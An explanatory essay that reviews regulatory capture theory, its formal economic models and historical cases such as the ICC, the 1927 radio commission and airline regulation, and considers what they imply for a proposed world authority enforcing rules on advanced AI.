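# How far regulators are captured, whether capture can be prevented, and what this implies for a world enforcer

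## What capture theory claims and what its critics dispute

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body that is supposed to control an industry comes to serve that industry instead. American political scientists and economists developed the theory between the 1950s and the 1970s, mostly from the record of federal commissions that oversaw railroads, airlines and trucking. It has since become a stock explanation for regulatory failure. Commentators on the left and the right used it after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, as did critics of the oil industry's regulator after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. Pessimists about capture often conclude that the only remedy is less regulation. In the edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue instead that much of the evidence for capture is poor, that most capture is partial and that institutions can limit it.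 The dispute matters for ordinary agencies, but it may matter more for proposals to give one world authority the power to enforce rules on advanced AI, since no higher authority could correct it.

### From Olney's letter to Stigler

In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to curb the railroads' abuse of their monopoly power over farmers and commercial shippers. Five years later Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to the railroad president Charles Perkins and advised against seeking the law's repeal. The wise course, he wrote, was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Olney explained that the courts had cut back the commission's functions, so its supervision of the railroads was "almost entirely nominal", yet it satisfied the public clamor for supervision. He expected the commission to lean further toward the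 railroads' view as it aged and to become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people".

Scholars and senators have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that railroads captured even the earliest national regulator. Carpenter and Moss point out that it is evidence only that one interested observer predicted this. The prediction also fits the next quarter-century badly. Huntington's *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952), which became a founding text of capture theory, describes railroads and courts as the commission's main opponents before the First World War, and farmers and shippers as its main supporters. Those supporters, backed by President Theodore Roosevelt, secured a 1906 law that let the commission set maximum rates. The commission's power peaked over the following decade, so if Olney was right, capture took nearly thirty years.

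Samuel Huntington, a political scientist, explained the later turn by arguing that an agency must have more political support than opposition to keep its powers, budget and independence. After the war the ICC lost its old allies. Shippers lost interest because the commission had ended the worst discrimination, and farm groups lost political influence as the country urbanized. The commission turned to railroad managers for support. It then backed the railroads' campaign to bring trucking under federal control, although it had conceded in 1932 that the demand came chiefly from railroads and that they wanted minimum charges rather than maximum ones. The railroads in turn led the opposition to a 1950 presidential plan to reorganize the commission. The Senate rejected the plan by 66 votes to 13 but let through near-identical plans for the trade and power commissions, though it also rejected one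 for the communications regulator. Huntington recommended keeping regulation but ending the ICC's independence and dividing its regulatory work among three commissions, for rail, water and highways, inside the Department of Commerce.

Marver Bernstein, another political scientist, generalized the pattern in a 1955 book on independent commissions. He proposed that they pass through gestation, youth, maturity and old age, losing vigor in maturity and declining afterwards. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, objects in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture* (2014) that this life-cycle metaphor is misleading, because people grow old without anyone attacking them. Posner thinks Bernstein was really describing conquest by the regulated firms.

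The Chicago economist George Stigler dropped the idea that regulators start out well and then decline. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is, as a rule, acquired by the industry and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He thought economists who denounced the ICC for favoring railroads might as well denounce a grocery chain for selling groceries.

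In Stigler's argument, the state's basic resource is its power to coerce. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler expected industries to want control over entry more than cash, because new entrants would claim a share of any cash. His example was the quota on oil imports, which cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

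Voters had little reason to fight the quota, because $5 billion spread over some 200 million Americans came to about $25 each. Few people will study oil policy, let alone organize against it, to save $25, but the quota may decide whether a refiner has a profitable year. This is the logic of concentrated and diffuse interests, in which a few parties that each have much at stake usually outwork many that each have little. ProMarket (2021), an online publication, traces the point to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that compact groups can more easily get their members to share the burden of acting together. In Stigler's account, elections do not fix the problem. A politician who refuses favors to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, and cannot stay in office on the scattered support of everyone who dislikes oil quotas, farm subsidies or unneeded navy shipyards.

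Stigler's evidence was weaker than his thesis. One test used state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better and where railroads specialized in long hauls for which trucks could not yet compete. Those factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The other main test asked whether larger and more urban occupations won licensing laws earlier. More than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and Stigler conceded that the results were "not robust". Even in the trucking test, farmers and road conditions influenced policy alongside the railroads, so the result does not show that one industry controlled policy. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists five core weaknesses in Stigler's article, starting with overclaiming,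 and gives his most famous sentence as the main example. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Later economists added competing interest groups and regulators with mixed motives to the theory, but the idea that policy is for sale persisted.

That picture explains much of the fear about a world enforcer, a proposed single global authority with the power to enforce a narrow set of rules, such as a ban on certain AI systems or weapons. If one existed, it would hold the power to coerce, the basic resource in Stigler's theory, over every developer and government within its remit. A handful of AI firms and powerful states would have an enormous stake in each ruling, while the benefits of a well-kept ban would be spread thinly across everyone. Permitted developers could use the rules to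 shut out rivals, or get inspectors to overlook their own breaches. Political competition would offer less protection than it does within a country. Stigler thought that rival parties limit what a governing party can extract for its favors, and that this limit weakens when one party controls entry into politics. A world enforcer would, by design, have no rival. The analogy is loose, because Stigler was writing about elected parties that can trade in every kind of policy, and an enforcer with a narrow remit would have less to sell. The worry is still serious, and how far it should count against a world enforcer depends on how common and how complete capture has been elsewhere.

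### A stricter definition

Carpenter and Moss blame much of the theory's success on loose standards of proof. Stigler advised scholars to infer what a policy was meant to do from what it did. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation shifts income from someone to someone else, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a federal limit on cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large firms had complied, they stopped asking for changes to the rule, and the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued it as a barrier to newcomers. He may have been right, but inertia, public support for the rule, or the general difficulty of changing American law would also explain why it didn't change. When capture and an innocent explanation predict the same visible outcome, they are observationally equivalent, and the outcome alone is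 not enough to tell which is correct.

The editors' definition tries to force that decision. Capture is the result or process by which regulation, in the text of the law or in its application, is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward what the regulated industry wants, through "the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do all of the following:

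- offer a defeasible account of the public interest, that is, one specific enough for evidence or argument to defeat it;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Intent is the most important requirement in the definition. An industry may gain from a rule without having captured the regulator, whether through coincidence, bureaucratic drift, a regulator's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also serves the industry. A motive for capture isn't enough to show it either, since regulated firms nearly always have one. The word "industry" is partly shorthand, as the editors accept that a labor union or another special interest could also capture a regulator. For a world enforcer, states would be the obvious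 addition to that list.

The account of the public interest is harder to supply. Carpenter and Moss mention the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics as possibilities, but do not choose between them. In a later ProMarket post, Carpenter suggests using the intent of statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This is more workable, but where an industry wrote the statute, as in many of Stigler's examples, an agency that carries it out faithfully will count as serving the public interest.

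The editors also widen what counts as capture. Huntington, Bernstein and Stigler were mainly worried about *entry-barrier capture*, in which established firms use regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think that *corrosive capture*, in which firms get rules weakened, left unenforced or repealed against the public interest, is now probably more common. They point to federal banking regulators who, in the 1990s and early 2000s, exempted national banks and federal thrifts from state mortgage laws. The two kinds of capture need different remedies, because deregulation might fix a captured licensing board but would give the firms behind corrosive capture what they wanted.

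*Cultural capture*, a term from the legal scholar James Kwak, describes how an industry can gain influence, not what that influence achieves. Without any bribe or threat, regulators come to see the world as the industry does, and may sincerely believe that they are serving the public. The editors apply the same standard to cultural capture as to any other kind. They do not count a shift in the intellectual climate toward an industry as capture if it happens for reasons other than the industry's influence, or if it does the public no harm.

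### Strong capture and pervasive capture

The editors distinguish the extent of capture from the question of whether a captured regulation is worth keeping, which earlier writers had treated as the same issue. They call capture *pervasive* or *limited* depending on how far special interests bend decisions, and *strong* or *weak* depending on whether the regulation is still worth having. Under weak capture, the public gets less than it should but is still better off than without the regulation. Under strong capture, it would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new policy and agency.

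Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the volume's closing chapter, express this as an inequality. Let B be the benefit of a regulation, K its cost and C the loss that capture causes, none of them negative. A regulation is worth having without capture if B − K is at least some threshold η. Capture is strong when it reverses that verdict:

B − K − C < η

The dividing line is therefore a loss of C′ = B − K − η. Some invented numbers show how it behaves.

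| B | K | η | Cutoff C′ | Loss C | What remains (B − K − C) | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 30 | weak |
| 100 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 0 | strong |
| 50 | 38 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 9 | strong |

In the first row, the industry has destroyed half of the regulation's net benefit of 60, and the regulation is still well above the threshold. In the last row, capture removes only 3, but the regulation was barely worth having, so this is enough to push it below the threshold. Capture can therefore be pervasive but weak, or limited but strong. Moss and Carpenter expect the two scales to move together in practice, but evidence of heavy industry influence at an agency is not enough to show that the agency should be abolished.

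The last row also shows the role of η, since the 9 that remains there is still a net good. The editors often describe strong capture as regulation that does net harm, but this matches the inequality only when η is zero. A positive η can be read as the value of the next best option, such as starting over with a new agency. On that reading, whether capture counts as strong depends partly on how easy the regulator is to replace, and a world enforcer might be very hard to replace. The inequality also allows C to exceed B, because a captured body with coercive powers could do harm of its own on top of failing at its job.

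This is useful for sorting arguments, but it is not a measurement. C requires estimating what the regulation would have achieved without the industry's interference, which nobody observes directly.

### Could any case meet the test?

Carpenter and Moss sum up their volume in three claims. The first is that scholars and commentators often misdiagnose capture because they accept weak evidence. The second is that deregulation is no cure-all and may itself be the work of special interests. The third is that capture can be prevented, at least at the margins, so research should focus on degrees of capture. They present the first claim as a criticism of existing work and the other two explicitly as hypotheses. They are more confident in the closing chapter, where they write that credible evidence of strong or pervasive capture is hard to find and that they suspect both are quite rare.

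How much weight that suspicion deserves depends on the definition of capture. Wallach, reviewing the volume in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, calls the definition exceptionally demanding because the public interest is so hard to identify. Wallach also reads the editors as conceding that probably no case meets the definition without controversy. The concession is in a footnote, which names the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former airline regulator, as the American case that seems to come closest, but says that even there the proof of industry intent and action "remains elusive". This is a little milder than Wallach's paraphrase, but the objection stands, because if the textbook example falls short, few others will do better.

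The editors admit that requiring proof of intent may lead them to under-diagnose capture, and they accept this because they think over-diagnosis is currently far more common. That policy is reasonable for a scholar deciding whether to accuse a particular agency, but it is a much weaker basis for saying how common capture is. Firms have every reason to leave no record of improper influence, so a test that requires such a record will find few cases whether capture is rare or widespread. The volume's case against careless diagnosis seems sound, but it does not establish that strong capture is rare. Support for that has to come from cases in which researchers looked closely and found that regulators had acted against an industry, or had sided with it for reasons the industry did not supply.

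Wallach's second complaint is that the volume, having narrowed the concept, then stretches it to cover lax enforcement, shared outlooks and even the opinions of academic economists. Wallach suspects a political purpose, since the old theory lent authority to deregulation and the new one could do the same for stricter rules. Calling an agency captured questions the good faith of anyone who defends it, and in practice this lets the accuser avoid showing that the agency's policy is wrong. The editors' own test would be a fair answer to this if people applied it, because it makes the accuser first state and defend an account of the public interest, but Wallach argues that some of the volume's contributors do not apply it.

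Posner suggests that the term "capture" should perhaps be retired for the sake of clarity. In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), Posner had already called it a poor term that would do for now. Forty years later, in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, Posner reserves it for cases where firms have in effect made war on an agency and won, and excludes regulation that a legislature designed to favor those firms from the start. Few modern agencies fit this definition. Since the 1970s much regulation has come from bodies such as the Environmental Protection Agency, which oversee many industries, and firms mostly want to make these bodies' rules less burdensome rather than use them against competitors. Carpenter and Moss agree that regulation has changed in this way but keep the word, because their definition already covers the weakening of rules. The disagreement is partly verbal, but it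 would affect how one judges a world enforcer. If the leading AI firms shaped its founding treaty to suit themselves at the public's expense, Carpenter and Moss could call the result capture, since their definition covers the law as well as its application. Posner's definition would exclude this case, because the enforcer would be doing what its founders intended.

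## Formal models of partial and preventable capture

Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, but he did not formally model how much they would get. Other economists did so over the following decades. In most of their models, the industry gets only part of what it wants, and in some, a legislature can design the regulator so that capture fails or does less damage. These models show which conditions capture depends on, but not how common it is, since their conclusions follow from assumptions. A world enforcer would not meet some of the conditions that make capture preventable.

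### A politician with two groups to please

In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), Sam Peltzman treated the regulator as a politician who wants support from both producers and consumers. A higher price wins support from producers and loses it among consumers, so the politician raises the price only until the next increase would lose more support than it gains. Near the monopoly price, which yields the highest profit, a further increase adds almost nothing to profit but still hurts consumers, so the politician keeps the price below that level.

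A simplified case shows how far short. Suppose consumers buy 100 − p units at price p, and each unit costs 20 to make. Profit is then (p − 20)(100 − p). Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, is (100 − p)²/2. A regulator who gives profit α times the weight of consumer surplus maximizes

α(p − 20)(100 − p) + (100 − p)²/2

and, if α is at least 1, chooses the price

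p = (120α − 100)/(2α − 1)

| Weight on profit (α) | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 200 |
| 3 | 52 | 1,536 | 1,152 | 512 |
| 10 | 57.9 | 1,596 | 886 | 718 |
| no limit | 60 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |

The last column is the value lost because some buyers go without. However heavily the regulator weights profit, the price never quite reaches the monopoly price of 60, so capture remains partial in Peltzman's sense. Even so, the industry already collects 96 percent of the monopoly profit at α = 3.

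Whether such capture is weak or strong depends on what would happen without the regulator. Suppose the industry would otherwise be an unregulated monopoly charging 60. A regulator who sets a price of 40 saves 600 of the 800 that monopoly would waste, so the capture is weak and the regulation is worth having unless it costs more than 600 to run. If competition would have kept the price at 20, a regulated price of 40 leaves the public worse off than no regulation, so the capture is strong, even though the regulator is no more biased toward the industry. Peltzman expected politicians to find both natural monopolies and highly competitive industries attractive to regulate, because regulation can move the price furthest there.

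Gary Becker, also at Chicago, explained in *A Theory of Competition among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) how waste limits what a group can extract. Favors usually cost the losers more than they give the winners, and the gap widens as the favor grows. In the example above, raising the price from 20 to 21 gives the industry 79 and costs consumers 79.50. Raising it from 39 to 40 gives the industry 41 and costs consumers 60.50, and the last step, from 59 to 60, gives the industry 1 and costs consumers 40.50. Consumers lose less with each step, but the industry's gain shrinks much faster, so the industry eventually has far less reason to push for another increase than consumers have to resist it.

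Becker's argument holds only if the losers notice the cost and can organize against it. The oil quota Stigler described cost the public twice what it was worth to the industry, yet it had lasted more than a decade when he wrote. Waste makes a political favor harder to keep, but it took much more than a two-to-one loss to make the quota politically untenable.

### Paying for an honest report

Peltzman and Becker said little about how a regulator's superiors might keep it honest. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) addresses that problem by splitting the government into two levels, a principal (Congress) and a supervisor (the agency) that oversees a regulated monopoly. The firm's costs are either low or high, and the firm knows which. The agency investigates and finds either proof of the firm's true costs or nothing. It can hide proof from Congress but cannot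 forge it.

A low-cost firm gains when Congress does not know its costs. Congress has to pay a high-cost firm enough to keep it in business, and a low-cost firm that passes as high-cost can collect the same payment with less effort. If the agency proves that the firm's costs are low, Congress can pay it less and the firm loses this gain. The firm will therefore offer the agency up to the value of the gain to stay silent. Laffont and Tirole think outright bribes are uncommon and hopes of a future job much more common. They also mention personal friendships and a firm's willingness not to criticize the agency in public.

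Congress can outbid the firm. Let S be the value of silence to the firm, and suppose the firm has to spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency something worth one dollar, because of the legal risk and because officials would rather have cash than dinners. The agency will report honestly if its bonus for presenting proof is at least

S/(1 + λ)

In an invented example where silence is worth 100 to the firm and λ is 0.25, a bonus of 80 is enough. Most of that is a transfer from taxpayers to officials, not a loss to society. Laffont and Tirole cite estimates that raising each dollar of US tax revenue causes about 30 cents of economic harm. At that rate, the bonus would cost society 24.

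Congress can instead reduce S, the firm's stake, by moving closer to reimbursing whatever the firm spends, because a reimbursed firm gains little by exaggerating its costs. But it also has less reason to economize, so its costs and prices rise. In Laffont and Tirole's solution, Congress uses both methods. The firm's power to corrupt lowers social welfare, but it also lowers the low-cost firm's profit, because Congress redesigns the contract to guard against corruption.

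Nobody pays a bribe in this solution, but the possibility of capture still causes losses, because preventing it requires bonuses and weaker incentives. Laffont and Tirole suggest that actual collusion is likely to be only the "tip of the iceberg". An agency's clean record may therefore mean that its safeguards are working, and it does not show that they were unnecessary or inexpensive.

In this model, the pressures of opposing groups can add up, whereas Becker expected such groups to hold each other back. Laffont and Tirole give the example of residents who live near a polluting plant. The firm wants Congress uninformed so that it can keep its extra profit. The residents want the same, because an uninformed Congress gives the firm weaker incentives, and the plant then produces and pollutes less. The firm's profit rises as the residents gain power, provided Congress can't close the plant.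 If it can, the residents' power may well hurt the firm. Consumers have no use for the power to hide information, because they want high output, which requires Congress to be informed. A developer and its home government could be in the position of the firm and the residents if both preferred an inspector's findings to stay secret. The government would then add to the pressure on the inspector instead of offsetting it, as one might have expected it to do.

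A ban would also be harder to protect this way than a regulated price. Congress can lower a monopoly's stake in secrecy by rewriting its contract, but a developer's gain from a hidden breach depends mostly on what the forbidden system is worth. If the system were worth $10 billion, and the developer had to spend two dollars to deliver one dollar of benefit, matching its best offer would take a $5 billion bonus. Making breaches less profitable and payoffs riskier looks more realistic than outbidding the developer.

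Laffont and Martimort (1994), in *Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior*, proposed dividing the work among several self-interested regulators, each with part of the evidence. A simplified example shows how this can make collusion easier to prevent. Suppose one regulator's silence is worth 100 to the firm if a second regulator has found nothing, but only 40 if the second has found something. A single regulator who saw all the evidence would know when to demand 100. A regulator who doesn't know what the other has found, and who wants to be sure that the firm accepts, can ask for only 40. Because the regulator can gain less from collusion, a smaller bonus for reporting evidence will prevent it.

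The result holds only for such "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. An inspector willing to risk a refusal could still ask for 100. Two inspectors who shared their information would also regain much of the knowledge that the division was meant to deny them.

All these remedies work only if someone above the regulator wants to use them. In Laffont and Tirole's model this is Congress, which they assume maximizes social welfare. They call the assumption an oversimplification, since interest groups influence legislators too, and defend it as a first step toward a fuller theory. They also suggest reading "the agency" as an agency together with the congressional committee that oversees it, and "Congress" as the remaining members. That reading allows the committee to be corrupt but still requires the remaining members to be honest.

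This is the most important limit on applying the model to a world enforcer. The enforcer's principal would presumably be the governments that created it, some of which would be home to the firms it inspected. A government that wanted to hide its own developer's breach would have no reason to pay inspectors for exposing it. Laffont and Tirole note that where no party is benevolent, it may be better to limit the scope of a regulator's authority. This supports giving a world enforcer a narrow remit, but leaves open who would make it use that remit honestly.

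### Favorable treatment without capture

A regulator's favorable treatment of big firms may not be evidence of any of these mechanisms. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modeled a regulator that no firm had influenced and found that large, established firms still fared better than others.

Carpenter's main example is drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The regulator wants to protect its reputation for keeping dangerous drugs off the market, and treats approval as irreversible because a later recall would not repair the damage. But patients press for quick approval. As trial results come in, the regulator revises its estimate of the drug's danger and approves the drug once the estimate is low enough. Waiting brings more information, which is more valuable when the regulator is more uncertain.

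This gives familiar firms an advantage. A drug's danger depends partly on the firm that makes it, and the regulator learns about the firm from its earlier applications. After t units of testing, the regulator's remaining uncertainty is

1/(1/s + t/σ²)

where s is its uncertainty at the start, measured as a variance, and σ² is the noise in the test results. Set σ² to 1, and suppose s is 2 for a drug from an unknown firm and 1 for a drug from a firm that the regulator knows thoroughly. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.25 then takes 3.5 units of testing for the unknown firm and 3 for the familiar one. Large firms submit more drugs, so the regulator knows them better and, on average, approves their drugs sooner. Within limits, this is true even of a familiar firm with a worse safety record than the average.

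The first drug for a disease also has an advantage. Carpenter assumes that patients who already have a treatment stop pressing for another. If 100 people have a disease and each drug cures 40 percent of those who take it, the first drug cures 40 people, the second can cure 24 of the remaining 60, and the third about 14 of the remaining 36. The political reward for approval shrinks each time, so the regulator takes longer over later drugs even when they are just as safe, though a much better drug can avoid this delay. Large firms benefit more often because they can more easily afford to enter a new market early, and they can also survive a delay that would ruin a start-up.

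The winners in this model are the ones capture theory predicts, but nobody has captured the regulator. Stigler had advised scholars to deduce a policy's purpose from its effects, but Carpenter writes that "Stigler was wrong". Evidence that big firms get faster approvals cannot by itself distinguish capture from neutral learning. This problem arises in practice. In 1995 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that drug companies with more applications received shorter reviews.

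A possible weakness of Carpenter's model is that it takes the flow of applications as given, although firms choose what to submit. If they submitted only good drugs, the regulator would have little left to learn. Carpenter replies that this could not last, because a regulator who trusted every application would soon attract bad ones.

Capture would also produce faster approvals for large firms, so the argument does not rule out capture at the FDA or any other agency. Carpenter shows that a firm's political influence and its early entry can reinforce each other. Telling the explanations apart requires evidence on which their predictions differ. For example, familiarity should help a small firm with a long record of applications, while political influence should help the firms that lobby most effectively, whatever their record. Similarly, if a world enforcer licensed established AI developers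 faster than newcomers, that would be a reason to investigate but not enough to show capture.

Nolan McCarty gives another explanation for pro-industry decisions in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's 2014 volume. In a complex field such as finance, a regulator may not know how a proposed rule would work. It can pay for its own expertise or rely on the industry's. The more complex the field, the more it costs the regulator to develop expertise, and the more the industry can gain from its own knowledge. In Wallach's summary, firms earn "expertise rents", and the legislature may even prefer an agency that sympathizes with those firms. McCarty argues that the public may still do better under such an agency than under a ban or no regulation, which would make this weak capture at worst.

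McCarty's diagnosis calls for different remedies from Laffont and Tirole's. A bonus for honesty does little to help an agency that is honest but can't interpret the evidence. Moss and Carpenter point out that dividing such an agency could backfire, because each part would have less expertise and rely more on the industry. McCarty recommends giving regulators in complex fields training and career paths that depend less on the firms they oversee.

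Wallach objects that McCarty's results depend on two questionable assumptions: that a regulator who spends enough can find out what a rule will do, and that firms fully understand the social costs of their behavior. Both seem doubtful for finance, and the second seems even more doubtful for advanced AI, whose developers cannot reliably predict what a new system will do. If the industry doesn't understand the danger either, a regulator that defers to it becomes less strict and may learn little in return.

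Regulators of complex industries also need not depend on what firms choose to disclose. Moss and Carpenter cite US drug regulation as a complex field in which regulation itself produces enough information to avoid this dependence. A company must run trials and submit the results before it can sell a drug, so the regulator gets information it would otherwise have to buy or take on trust.

### Threats and public job offers

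Other models give more reason for pessimism. *Capture by Threat* (2003), by Ernesto Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella, considers interest groups that can harm an official, for example through lawsuits, smear campaigns or violence. An official who would refuse any bribe may still give in to a threat. Threats can also require few resources, since a group does not have to carry out a threat that succeeds. Dal Bó's review of the field, *Regulatory Capture* (2006), includes such coercion among the alternatives to Laffont and Tirole's approach.

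Threats raise the bonus needed to secure honest reporting. If a firm offers an official 80 for silence and threatens a loss of 50 for speaking out, a bonus of 80 is no longer enough. The principal would have to offer 130 or protect the official well enough to make the threat empty. States can threaten people more effectively than most firms, and a world enforcer's inspectors would be citizens of some state, often with families and future careers there.

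Laffont and Tirole also assumed that the firm and the agency could make a secret deal and keep to it. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, dropped this assumption. An official who hides evidence in return for a promised bribe cannot sue if the firm fails to pay. The firm would still pay if cheating one official made the next refuse to cooperate, but the next official can't see whether a secret bribe was paid. The firm therefore saves money by breaking its promise, and officials, expecting this, refuse the deal. A job works better than a bribe because it is public. When a firm gives a lenient official a well-paid job, later officials can see that it rewards leniency, so the firm has a reputation to protect.

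In the model, the firm deals with a new expert from the agency in each period. Its product is worth G to it and is unsafe with probability q. If the product is unsafe, the expert finds evidence of this, and with probability h has no way to hide it. The firm multiplies the value of the next period by a factor δ, which is close to 1 if the firm is patient or deals with the agency often. The largest extra salary that it can credibly promise for a favorable report is

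δq(1 − h)G/(1 − δqh)

Above that amount, breaking the promise would save the firm more than future leniency is worth. In De Chiara and Schwarz's example, q = 0.5, h = 0.8, G = 20, and hiding evidence costs the expert 0.5. If δ is 0.2, the firm can promise at most 0.43, which doesn't cover the expert's cost, so capture fails. If δ is 0.9, it can promise 2.8, and the principal would have to offer a bonus of 2.3 for each unfavorable report to prevent capture.

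Capture through jobs is therefore easier where a few long-lived firms deal repeatedly with the same regulator, as the leading AI developers would with a world enforcer. It is also hard to prove. Officials only have to notice whom the firms hire, so there may be no agreement to discover, and a firm can plausibly say it hired a former regulator for their skills. Carpenter and Moss's definition requires evidence of the industry's intent and action, but an investigator might find only a series of ordinary-looking appointments.

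The advantage of jobs over bribes has limits. De Chiara and Schwarz find that bribery can also work if officials can tell their successors whether the firm paid and lose nothing by doing so, or if the firm and the official have some way to enforce a secret deal. In either case, restrictions on hiring may push firms back toward bribes, so hiring and bribery need to be tackled together.

A complete ban on officials joining the industry would stop firms from capturing them with job offers, but the industry would lose people who understand regulation. De Chiara and Schwarz usually prefer a conditional ban, under which only officials who reported evidence against the firm may join the industry. An official then gains nothing by hiding evidence, because a report that favors the firm rules out a job in the industry.

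The conditional ban has drawbacks. It keeps officials out of the industry even when they truthfully report finding nothing wrong with a safe product. If a firm's behavior affects safety, the firm may invest less in safety, because more unfavorable reports would let it hire more of the experts it wants. The ban also works only if officials cannot invent evidence, since otherwise it would reward false alarms. These problems could be serious for a world enforcer if most people qualified to inspect advanced AI systems came from a few developers and hoped to return to them. An inspector who cleared a compliant laboratory would have to find a career elsewhere, so many of the best candidates might decline the job.

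## Famous cases of capture re-examined

Formal models can identify the conditions under which capture works, but finding out how often those conditions hold requires evidence from real agencies. Several researchers have used hearings, inspection reports and private correspondence to check whether the agencies that critics most often call captured really were. The case for capture looks strongest for airlines and trucking before 1980 and for the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, and weakest for radio in the 1920s. Offshore drilling and coal mining are harder to judge, because elected politicians often wanted the same things as the industry.

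### Radio in 1927

In the early 1920s the Commerce Department licensed American radio stations. A federal court in Illinois ruled in 1926 that the department could not add its own conditions to a license. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, stations were then free to ignore their assigned frequencies, power limits and hours, and widespread interference followed. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which set up the Federal Radio Commission. The new commission soon refused to widen the broadcast band, which ran from 550 to 1,500 kilohertz, to make room for more stations.

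The economist Thomas Hazlett presented this refusal as a model case of entry-barrier capture, because a narrow band kept out competitors to the existing broadcasters. He later challenged the need for the commission as well, arguing in his book *The Political Spectrum* that the Commerce Department had already worked out how to recognize stations' property rights in the early 1920s. An essay in ProMarket attributes the capture charge to the economist Ronald Coase, but Carpenter and Moss point out that Coase's 1959 article criticized the design of broadcast regulation without alleging capture.

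David Moss and Jonathan Decker, in *Capturing History* (2014), found little support for Hazlett's account in the historical record. As Wallach recounts, Hazlett had relied heavily on one magazine, *Radio Broadcast*, for his claim that broadcasters were happy to limit the band. Moss and Decker found that many other groups opposed a wider band. Engineers expected new channels to cause interference, manufacturers worried that existing receivers would become obsolete, and amateur operators did not want to lose more of the usable spectrum to commercial stations. Broadcasters were divided, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion. Moss and Carpenter conclude that the evidence of capture in this episode is "essentially zero". They add that broadcasters hardly needed to apply improper pressure, since every major interest group supported the decision.

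That last claim goes a little too far if some broadcasters were the leading advocates of a wider band. The editors' introduction to *Regulatory Case Studies* (2014), the part of the volume containing Moss and Decker's chapter, describes the incumbents as among the least unified groups on the issue. This weakens Hazlett's account more than Moss and Decker's, because Hazlett's depends on the incumbents having known what they wanted and pushed for it.

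Wide support for the 1927 decision doesn't show that it was a good one. Listeners who already owned a radio had reason to protect it, while people who might have started new stations, or listened to them ten years later, had much less influence. The commission may have made a mistake without being captured. One decision also can't show that the commission was free of capture in its other decisions. The historian Robert McChesney has argued that its 1928 reallocation of frequencies favored commercial stations at the expense of educational ones, and Moss and Decker's evidence on the 1927 decision does not settle that dispute.

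### Airlines and trucking

Congress extended the ICC's control from railroads to interstate trucking in 1935, and in 1938 it created the agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB). For the next four decades, companies needed federal permission to enter the trucking or airline business or to change their prices. Critics accused both agencies of running cartels for the firms they regulated.

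The evidence for the charge is good. A Senate subcommittee led by Edward Kennedy investigated the CAB in 1975 and found that the board had approved none of the 79 companies that applied to start scheduled interstate service between 1950 and 1974. Flights within California and Texas, which the board did not regulate, often cost about half as much as interstate flights of similar length. Carpenter and Moss quote Donald Baker of the Justice Department, who told the subcommittee that the board's wide discretion was to blame and that regulatory agencies had generally used such discretion to favor the firms they regulated. In trucking, companies paid one another for ICC operating permits, which would have been worth little if anyone could have got one. After Congress opened the industry in 1980, the body that sets American accounting standards told trucking companies to write off the permits' value.

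This evidence shows that the firms gained at their customers' expense, but it shows less clearly why. The 1938 law required the board to promote aviation as well as regulate it, so officials who protected the existing airlines could believe they were doing what Congress had asked. Carpenter and Moss concede this gap in the proof. Under Posner's narrower definition, the case might not count as capture, because much of the protection was in the statute from the start.

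The protection also ended. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978 and a law opening trucking to competition in 1980, and the CAB closed at the end of 1984. Stigler's theory does not predict this, since the firms still had concentrated interests and their customers were still scattered.

The political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk offered an explanation in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985). As Wallach summarizes it, capture theory itself changed how politicians talked about regulation, which made it easier for them to serve the public at large. The leaders of the criticized commissions came to accept the critique and started loosening the rules themselves, and Congress followed. Deregulation attracted Democrats such as Kennedy and President Jimmy Carter as well as Republicans such as Ronald Reagan. Derthick and Quirk thought the regulated industries put up surprisingly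 little resistance, although the truckers and their union lobbied hard against the 1980 law.

Wallach finds it amazing that Carpenter and Moss's volume never cites this book. In Wallach's view, the old capture theory, whatever its faults, was one of the most politically influential pieces of social science ever, and there is a consensus that the public gained from cheaper flights and lower trucking rates. So the theory helped to break industry's control of regulators in at least two cases, airlines and trucking, even though it exaggerated how complete such control is.

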